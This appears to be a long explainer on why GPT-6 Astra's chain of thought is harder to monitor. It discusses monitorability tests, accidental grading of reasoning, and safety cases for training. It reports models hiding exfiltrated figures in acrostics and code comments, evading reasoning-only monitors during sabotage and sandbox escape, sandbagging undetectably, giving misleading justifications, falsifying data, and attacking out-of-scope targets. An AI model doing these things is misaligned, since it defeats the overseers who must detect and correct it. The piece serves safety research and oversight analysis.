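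Astra's chains of thought revealed less, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the difference disappeared. But that comparison favors Astra, because users choose a model's effort setting, not how much it writes. At the same medium effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

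The results also varied by type of test:

- On SHADE-Arena, where the model has a secret side task, and on health questions with missing evidence, Astra's longer chains were about as revealing as Sol's.
- On coding tasks that the model can pass only by cheating, Astra was harder to monitor in short chains but not in long ones. It tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing a rule.
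- On health questions that include a patient's opinion, and on a test of destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even in long chains. The change that testers had introduced affected its answers, but its reasoning gave an independent-looking justification.

OpenAI does not take Astra's softer wording in the coding tasks as proof that the model was hiding anything on purpose. The justifications that look independent are more troubling, because a monitor can read one in full without learning what influenced the answer. Asking the model to reason for longer did not solve this.

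The better results from watching actions are also less encouraging than they look. Astra did improve in two tests, including the one with patients' opinions, where its final answers mentioned the influence more often. But in SHADE-Arena, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous comments in the page's code. Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the figures, and OpenAI says it was no less inclined to hide them.

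### Control over the chain of thought

Astra also had far more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. In chains of reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction.

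In one example, the testers asked for alternating capital and lowercase letters. Astra solved an entire physics problem that way, while GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to comply. In another, they asked the models to name an official known by a nickname without thinking about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. It could therefore keep its reasoning off the subject, but a model may remember a fact like this one, so the example does not show that Astra could conceal its working on a hard problem.

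### Results when OpenAI asked Astra to misbehave

In a second group of tests, OpenAI told Astra to do something forbidden and removed that instruction from the monitor's input. One test started from OpenAI employees' real coding sessions, which were moved to an isolated copy of the company's systems. Astra had to complete the programming task and also carry out sabotage, such as transferring a model's protected parameters. In another test, OpenAI gave Astra 40 coding tasks in sandboxes, enclosures meant to limit what a program can reach, that had flaws.

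| What Astra had to do | Monitor that saw only reasoning | Monitor that saw reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage OpenAI's copied systems | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did | Evasion was close to zero against a monitor built for the test |
| Escape a sandbox and disable a monitoring process | Astra evaded it, especially at low effort | No successful evasion |
| Attack a planted target, knowing that a monitor was reading its reasoning | Caught far fewer attacks than the 100% it caught when Astra did not know | Caught 100% |
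| Do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and hide it | Caught under 11%, compared with nearly 100% for Sol | OpenAI's general monitor caught almost none, from either model |

In the first three tests, monitoring Astra's actions made up for most of what its reasoning no longer revealed, because it is hard to disable a monitoring process without doing something visible. OpenAI's working system was less reliable than the specialised monitor. It sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the highest priority, so the security team would not have been paged. In one run, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a small, permitted test. Even a specialised monitor with access to everything did not flag the request.

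In the planted-target test, OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out the attack, because it rarely misbehaved in this way unprompted. OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra unexpectedly responded by writing much less, and some of its successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning at all.

Sandbagging is a different kind of problem, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model meant it. When OpenAI told the models to sandbag, their accuracy on the dangerous-knowledge questions fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. In a similar test on software tasks, the monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught none of the sandbagging when Astra was instructed to hide it. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This also weakens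 the card's other results, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it.

OpenAI also looked for hidden messages in ordinary text. It asked Astra to secretly solve a difficult mathematics problem while working on software, using problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some, but a monitor with full access always detected the mathematics. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely confined to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. But the monitor was already looking for irrelevant mathematics, and the calculations for such problems are hard to disguise. The written reasoning needed to plan sabotage might concern file names and schedules and look entirely innocent.

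### The UK institute's estimate

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release, and OpenAI published a summary in the system card. The institute estimated that Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes.

The institute warns that the estimate may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and that its own testing time was limited. The estimate also covers only mathematics, and a wider range of tasks gave a lower one of about 19 minutes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could do many more tasks without reasoning than earlier models. Together these results make a large increase in this ability likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

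In the institute's controllability tests, Astra followed instructions in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. OpenAI's rates are lower for both models, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed, but both show a large rise from Sol to Astra. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more phrases with no clear meaning. The institute also found preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning became less legible later in long tasks.

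The institute also reported that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. Outside users normally see these summaries instead of the full reasoning, so anyone relying on them to monitor Astra would have had little to read.

The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not have time to test whether Astra actually evaded monitors during long tasks, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

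### Is Astra better aligned?

OpenAI released Astra despite these findings because it considered the model better aligned than Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Being harder to monitor also makes it harder to confirm that a model is safer.

The most useful evidence comes from tests that judge what Astra did.

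| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target during a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

These are large improvements. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model on them. The office test used deliberately confusing tasks. When OpenAI also gave the models its rules on when to ask the user for approval, as it does by default, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. The difference in normal use is therefore smaller than in the table.

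OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct by Astra in 34 of them and by Sol in 73. But the monitor judged misconduct by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less incriminating reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving better. The result therefore depends partly on how much the chain of thought reveals, which had declined. Astra mentioned in 9.6% of these tasks that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned this, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol, though this check would miss any test awareness the models did not write down.

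Results from outside testers were more mixed. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra also often wrote that it was being tested, including in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting. Because of these statements and the short time available, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misconduct substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

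The UK institute placed Astra in simulated cyber tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions forbade internet access more clearly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it may have thought the attacks were harmless. But it sometimes asked for permission and went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

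The evidence supports a limited version of OpenAI's claim, that Astra respected restrictions much more often than Sol in the situations OpenAI tested. Astra's behaviour elsewhere is less certain, and on 9 September OpenAI wrote in a revision of the card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

### What happened to each kind of commitment

OpenAI does not appear to have broken an architecture commitment, because it had not made one. Adler's red line was an informal expectation. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation to prefer designs that require written reasoning. Astra still needs written reasoning to solve the harder mathematics problems, but it can do much more without it than Sol could. The answer depends on how many loops Astra uses and what a comparable standard model would have cost, and OpenAI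 has published neither.

Outsiders cannot tell from public evidence whether OpenAI kept its process commitment to put no direct pressure on the chain of thought. The company is fairly confident that it did, but it also reports that Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Accidental pressure is one possible explanation, and only someone with access to the training records could rule it out.

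The release also strained OpenAI's commitments about outcomes. OpenAI had said for years that it was working to preserve CoT monitoring, and then released a model whose reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. Its promise to refuse further degradation "beyond a limit" applies only to later declines. OpenAI warns that a few more declines like this one would probably make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misconduct. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing". By its own account, OpenAI kept its smaller promise of additional monitoring by extending monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools.

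OpenAI has the best record on disclosure. It promised to report monitorability and controllability for new frontier models, and it reported both in detail, including results that made Astra look bad. Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers for this kind of reporting in 2025. Constantin notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to file this information with the EU's AI Office.

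OpenAI's main omission is Astra's architecture. According to Kahn, Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about it in the future, but the company did not commit to a date. OpenAI also has no plans to offer a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off, so outside researchers cannot repeat the single-pass tests under the same conditions unless the company gives them special access.

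## Finding out why reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's tests show that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did, but the scores alone do not explain why. The cause matters because different causes need different remedies, and because most promises about readable reasoning guard against only one cause. For example, a laboratory might keep its promise never to grade the chain of thought, but its base model (the network before any training in reasoning) could still improve so much that it no longer needs to write much down. Similarly, a bug in the training code could penalise candid reasoning even if the laboratory keeps a promise to build only standard transformers.

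| Possible cause | A promise that would not prevent it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Graders see the reasoning by accident | To use only standard transformers | Fix the code and retrain |
| Grading the answers also changes the reasoning | Not to grade the reasoning | Change how rewards affect the reasoning |
| The base model predicts text better | Either of these | Use a smaller model that reasons for longer |
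| The model computes more between tokens | Not to grade the reasoning | Run fewer loops or change the design |
| The model learns from text by earlier models | Either of these | Filter or replace the data |

The cleanest way to identify a cause is to train two models that differ in only one respect, but at Astra's size that would be extremely expensive. Researchers mostly work with smaller models, with copies saved at different stages of training, or with successive products, which usually differ in several ways at once.

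### When graders read the reasoning by accident

Grading the chain of thought is the best understood of these causes. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model using penalties from a monitor that read its reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much, it kept cheating and hid its intent from the monitor.

OpenAI aims to avoid such grading, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had done some by accident while training released models. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The graders were language models that read the record of each attempt at a task and gave it a score, which fed into the reward. In the affected runs, the record included the chain of thought. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect such exposure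 automatically and scanned its past training runs.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outsiders before publishing them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main lines of evidence that the accident did little harm. OpenAI found that letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on monitorability, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

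The reviewer concluded that this evidence resolved about 80% of the extra concern the news had raised about deploying the models. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect, but not a small bias in the graders that added up over a very long training run.

Redwood illustrates this with a hypothetical model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores. The grader penalizes only those attempts. OpenAI used the affected grader for 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so it would penalize 15 attempts in every million (Redwood's review gives ten times that figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. Its monitorability score would not change, because the rest of its reasoning would be as informative as before. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario unlikely but could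 not share their reasons.

The comparison of graders was also too coarse to detect a small bias. OpenAI found that a grader with access to the reasoning agreed with a grader without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If those two disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If so, a 1% effect on 1.5% of the attempts would involve up to 1.5 billion tokens, which Redwood thinks is more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability decays has used.

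OpenAI had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the measured properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, but points out that a rare admission of a bad motive might disappear much faster than a general tone of confidence. It would like OpenAI to test for that directly.

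Another small piece of evidence favours OpenAI. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that, on chains of 10,000 characters, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 0.3% of the time. The rate was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is not on the list of affected models. The accident therefore did not produce anything like the control that Astra later showed. But both rates are so close to zero that the test could hardly have detected a subtle change.

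Even in Redwood's bad scenario, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the model would need to reason about the act to plan it. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had bad motives. Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed such evidence.

How reassuring the findings are depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood writes that they look very reasonable if the missing details are favourable, but would not convince anyone who suspected the company of presenting evidence selectively. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

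### Anthropic's errors, and the records that would rule one out

Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three disclosures. In a risk update on Claude Mythos, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had earlier described a different error in the Opus 4.6 system card. That error exposed far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. The third disclosure is that some of Opus 4's chains of thought were also exposed. Redwood describes that incident as a miscommunication about the exposure.

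Anthropic's 8% is hard to compare with OpenAI's 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether OpenAI's figure covers all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it. Neither figure measures how strongly the reward responded to what the model wrote in its reasoning, and a grader that saw all of the reasoning but ignored it would do no harm.

The mistake also recurred, which is more worrying. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the first technical error in Opus 4.6. Such mistakes may become more common as laboratories hand more of their engineering to AI systems, which tend to do well on whatever someone is likely to check but could miss errors nobody is looking for.

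Both companies meant to avoid grading the reasoning, so a policy against it is poor evidence that it never happened. The following records would be much better evidence:

- the exact text that each grader received, searched for passages from the chain of thought;
- the code that assembled this text, with the date of every change;
- every component of the reward, including penalties for length, which put pressure on the reasoning even if no grader reads it;
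- the results of trials in which engineers exposed some reasoning on purpose, to find out how often the detection system notices;
- the source of any model-written text used in training, since a new model could learn habits from an older one whose reasoning had been graded.

Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research will receive relevant training data and records of training interventions from OpenAI under the agreements OpenAI signed in November. Apollo will use this material to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers.

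Even if complete records showed that no grader ever saw the reasoning, grading could still have changed it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which rewarding only the answer can alter the reasoning. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because a model's reasoning influences the answer that follows it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces both when the answer earns a reward.

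Redwood considers it very plausible that this kind of spillover, or training on text from earlier models, does more damage than the small amount of accidental grading of the chain of thought. It therefore warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the chain of thought. OpenAI's process commitment rules out direct pressure on the reasoning, but the company could fully comply and still affect the reasoning indirectly by training on the answers.

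### OpenAI's study of the other causes

*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which introduced OpenAI's test suite, warned that monitorability might not survive further scaling or changes in training methods or data. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how monitorability is affected by pretraining (the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Its authors included Pachocki and Korbak, who had finished his work on it before leaving the company. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

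The researchers used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability. They found that:

- lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought;
- some architectural changes do so too;
- reinforcement learning can increase control over the chain of thought;
- so can training on model-generated data.

They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale towards more intelligent systems.

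Proxies for monitorability let researchers study the causes separately. Before training a base model to write long chains of thought, a laboratory can test it on questions it must answer without writing out its reasoning. If the model already does well, later reinforcement learning cannot explain that ability. Testing the monitorability of the finished model would combine the effects of every training stage.

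The researchers call both proxies imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. The proxies might also miss some losses of monitorability. On health questions, for example, Astra gave justifications that made its answers look independently reached. Its skill at answering without reasoning does not explain this, and nobody had told it to disguise what had influenced its answers.

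OpenAI's result is therefore better evidence for a forecast about the direction of change than for an explanation of Astra in particular. It shows that four factors can each push a proxy upwards, but not how much of Astra's decline each one caused.

### Better prediction means less need to write

Pretraining may be the hardest cause to remove, because laboratories want its effects. This stage teaches a model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity measures how well it does this on text held back from training:

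log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%. Most of this seemingly small improvement has to come from the difficult tokens, because GPT-3.5 already predicted the easy ones well.

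Better prediction might reduce a model's need for written reasoning. Much human text gives a conclusion without the working. To predict the result of a calculation in a report, or the next line of a complicated program, a model has to do some of the working internally in a single forward pass, and pretraining rewards it for getting better at this.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December, collects evidence that lower perplexity in a base model is strongly correlated with greater ability without a chain of thought (CoT) in the models built on it. The post argues that lowering perplexity reliably makes models harder to monitor, and that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect. In it, draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish its base models' perplexities alongside their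 no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

This correlation could have other explanations, because newer models tend to be larger and to have different data and designs as well as lower perplexity. In an earlier OpenAI experiment with a series of models, larger models were harder to monitor at the same level of performance, which makes a causal link more likely. But those models differed in size as well as in how well they predicted text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of prediction.

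In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If perplexity is the main cause, no-CoT capability should also have changed little until GPT-5.2 and then risen quickly. A steady rise throughout would suggest another cause, such as reinforcement learning.

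The perplexity figures also have problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divided text into tokens differently from later models, and a model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text with each one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-back data.

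Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokenization, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. So researchers could compare them by giving both models the same questions to answer without reasoning. A large difference in the results would show that perplexity is not the whole explanation.

If perplexity turns out to be the main cause, neither a ban on looping nor a ban on grading would preserve readable reasoning for long. A laboratory would have to accept a weaker base model, pay for a smaller model to reason at greater length, or find another way to monitor. OpenAI expects the problem to grow. Pachocki predicts that as log-perplexity approaches 0.7, new capabilities will emerge and the main methods of checking whether a model is well aligned will decline further.

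### Does the November study contradict what OpenAI said about Astra?

In September, OpenAI's Pachocki said that chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring was getting weaker for reasons unrelated to architecture. Two days later, OpenAI made a narrower claim in the Astra system card, writing that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes had not caused the rise in CoT controllability. In November, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT.

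The November finding is compatible with the system card. It links architecture to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and attributes increases in control over written reasoning to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. A looped model might solve harder problems without writing out the steps but be no better at following an instruction to reason in capital letters.

Pachocki's broader statement is harder to reconcile with the study. Greater no-CoT capability is one cause of weaker monitoring, so an architecture that increases it would contribute. He could still be right about Astra if its design differs from those that raised no-CoT capability in the study, or if its limited looping made little difference. But Astra's reasoning revealed less mainly because it was shorter and more often empty, as one would expect from a model that needs to write less. This does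 not show that looping was responsible, since a better base model could have had the same effect.

The two explanations also overlap. A laboratory adopts a new architecture partly because it predicts text better with the same compute, as the small models that feed internal states forward did. That improvement, measured as lower perplexity, may increase what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. One researcher could reasonably attribute the result to architecture and another to general capability.

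OpenAI could narrow this down by training two smaller models, one looped and one standard, until their perplexities matched, and then comparing what each could do without writing out its reasoning. Any remaining difference would be due to some effect of the design other than its effect on prediction. If Astra works with a variable number of repetitions, as the model built by Geiping and colleagues did, OpenAI could run a test that takes less compute, which is to give Astra fewer repetitions and measure how much its no-CoT scores fall. This test would show little if Astra was trained with a fixed number of repetitions, because it might break at any other number.

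### Why reinforcement learning seemed to help and then to hurt

The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's March 2026 study, reinforcement learning cut models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. Six months later, OpenAI found that Astra's control had risen during reinforcement learning, and in November it listed this training as one of the causes of increased control.

Both findings can be correct, because "reinforcement learning" covers many kinds of training. The March result came from rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. That reward does not depend on how the reasoning is written. Training for a model like Astra also involves long assignments in which it uses tools and exchanges messages with people and other models, and developers supervise much of that text. Learning to follow detailed instructions in these assignments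 may also make the model more likely to follow them in its reasoning. This would resemble the spillover from answers to reasoning described above, but nobody has shown that it explains Astra.

Longer reasoning may account for part of the March result. GPT-5.2 followed instructions 15.4% of the time on the original tests but 0.2% of the time in chains of 10,000 characters. If training lengthened the reasoning, the score could fall without any change in how well the model controls a passage of a given length. OpenAI avoided this problem when comparing Astra with earlier models by using chains of similar length.

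The effect of reinforcement learning on monitorability itself also varies. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that training on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning more revealing even when no one is aiming for that. The study links the gain to the model settling on a narrower set of reasoning patterns, which makes its responses more predictable, and attending more to the user's prompt. But problems that were too hard produced almost no gain, and training with longer contexts could reduce the gain even when performance improved. In the two large runs that OpenAI studied in 2025, monitorability held up overall but fell on science questions with hints, where the model learned to write less.

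The March result was accurate for the training it covered, but it gave little reason to expect that models would remain unable to control their reasoning. A laboratory whose safety argument depends on low controllability has to test controllability again whenever the training changes.

### What models learn from other models' text

OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate text written by older ones. Redwood Research worries that this could pass down flaws, including any effects of accidental grading that OpenAI failed to detect. A reader of Redwood's review suggested that imitation could do harm even if the older model's reasoning was perfectly candid, because the new model might learn that reasoning is supposed to look a certain way. Neither Redwood nor the reader knows how much this matters in practice.

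Training on ordinary documents can also make reasoning harder to monitor. Reilly Haskins and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. They then trained it on documents describing a monitor that read the model's reasoning and would have the model shut down if it found signs of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no grader penalised the chain of thought. The model nevertheless kept denying defects and made its strategy harder to read.

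The experiment used documents written to produce this result, so it does not show that normal training data would have the same effect. But the internet now contains a lot of discussion of how laboratories monitor their models, and a model may have been trained on much of it. Laboratories could remove that text from the training data, though this would not be enough if the model could still infer that it was being monitored.

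### Can training restore readable reasoning?

Some of the damage appears to be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about what it then does. This stage uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for.

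The model writes several chains of thought and answers for the same prompt. The training program then checks how much more likely each answer is after its own chain than after the chains in the group on average. For an answer *o* with its own chain *z*, the reward is

(1/|*o*|) × [log *P*(*o* | *z*) − log(average of *P*(*o* | *z*ₖ) over all the chains)]

where |*o*| is the length of the answer and every probability also depends on the prompt. Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the chain would reveal nothing about which answer was coming.

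A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model for changing which answers it draws from a given chain of reasoning. They also cap the reward for chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones.

They tested the method on three models whose reasoning researchers had damaged on purpose.

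| What had damaged the reasoning | Measure | Damaged model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for brevity | Readability and completeness, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Penalties from a monitor | Share of cheating that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Share of deceptive denials that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the first case, the undamaged model had scored 3.79 on science questions. The extra training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the training had not covered, it recovered only 24%. The paper's abstract claims that the method restores most or all of the lost monitorability, which overstates the mathematics result.

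The other two models also behaved better after the training. The one that had learned to evade a monitor cheated on 27% of programming tasks, down from 86%, and the one that had learned to deny product defects did so in 25% of cases, down from 56%. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between revealing a strategy and replacing it. In the programming tests, they found that most of the improvement in correct solutions came from the model writing different reasoning, which then led to honest code. This is a good outcome, but it means that the training changed the model's behaviour as well as making it easier to see.

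The choice of measure affects how well the method appears to work. With the penalty that discourages private codes, the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other solutions. Without the penalty, it caught 54.5% but wrongly flagged 20.1%. The version without the penalty would score higher on OpenAI's g-mean², at about 0.44 compared with 0.36, but a company that had to investigate every alarm would probably prefer the version with the penalty.

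The training also made undamaged models easier to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a response would be unsafe, with accuracy on safe and unsafe responses weighted equally. A simple classifier that used the model's internal states also improved, which is encouraging for laboratories that hope to combine both kinds of monitoring.

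All these models were far smaller than Astra, and it is unknown whether the improvement would last through further training or hold in a model trying to evade monitors. The method also addresses only part of the problem, because it can make a model more likely to write down what it is doing but does not make the model need to do so.

The method also complicates process commitments because it applies pressure directly to the chain of thought, though to make the text more informative. A laboratory that had promised never to train the chain of thought at all might be unable to repair it without breaking that promise. A promise that ruled out only grading for good appearance or acceptable content would still allow the method.

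Making models depend on written reasoning again would require limiting what they can do internally. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training models to end forward passes early when the next token is easy to predict, which would leave less computation for hidden reasoning. This would have the opposite effect to looping. It remains a proposal, and laboratories would have to give up some of the internal computation that makes their models better.

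OpenAI has not yet reversed the decline in how easily its leading models' reasoning can be monitored. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in the autumn, evades CoT monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch the sabotage and escape attempts that OpenAI tested.

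## Whether a safety case still holds when monitoring weakens

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can still hold after losing some evidence if the remaining evidence is strong enough. The more OpenAI's argument relies on its models' written reasoning, the more it weakens as the models become harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist gave the fullest account of this reliance in *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release.

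Pachocki notes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations. Laboratories have two main ways to train models to behave well, and he finds weaknesses in both. They can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the lesson may not extend beyond the situations that training covered. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly out of bounds. Laboratories can also build on the good behaviour described in the text a model first learned from, but enough training on hard goals can teach the model to bend its principles to suit the task.

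Pachocki therefore considers the ability to check these methods "arguably even more important" than the methods themselves, and CoT monitoring has been OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking them. When the company released its early reasoning model o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it.

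He claims only that monitoring the chain of thought covers the extra capability a model gains by reasoning in text. A harmful tendency that doesn't need such reasoning may never appear in the chain of thought. Monitoring therefore covers less as models learn to do more without written reasoning, as Astra has.

### OpenAI's argument for continuing a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and offers guidelines for writing them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so a laboratory would need a separate argument for using or releasing the model.

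The top claim of such a case would be that the run can continue without unacceptable risk. The guidelines suggest three supporting claims, with evidence for each.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What readable reasoning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not teach misconduct | Agents and staff check the training tasks; graders penalise cheating; limits on how often the model recognises tests can block the run | Signs of cheating that looks like honest work, and of test recognition |
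| The model cannot escape | Sandboxes and networks withstand attacks by versions of the model saved during training | Nothing directly |
| Staff would catch misconduct in time | A live monitor misses few cases; urgent alerts reach someone on call and pause the run; nobody can alter the transcripts | Part of what the monitor reads |

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is well aligned, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. A loss of monitorability therefore weakens the safety case most during training, when OpenAI has the least other evidence about the model.

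Containment looks the most independent of the three. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company requires the limits on an agent to hold even when the agent tries to get round them. OpenAI tests those limits by having its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

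Those discoveries let OpenAI fix real flaws, but the method assumes that the attacking models do their best. OpenAI has said it probably could not reliably detect Astra underperforming on purpose. If a model found a gap and did not report it, the containment would look stronger than it was. There is no public sign that any model has done this, but to rule it out, OpenAI would have to read the attackers' reasoning or find some other way to detect deliberate failure.

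The claim about training depends more directly on readable reasoning, because a laboratory has to recognise cheating before it can stop rewarding it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor reading the chain of thought could recognise cheating effectively, even if it was a weaker model than the one it monitored.

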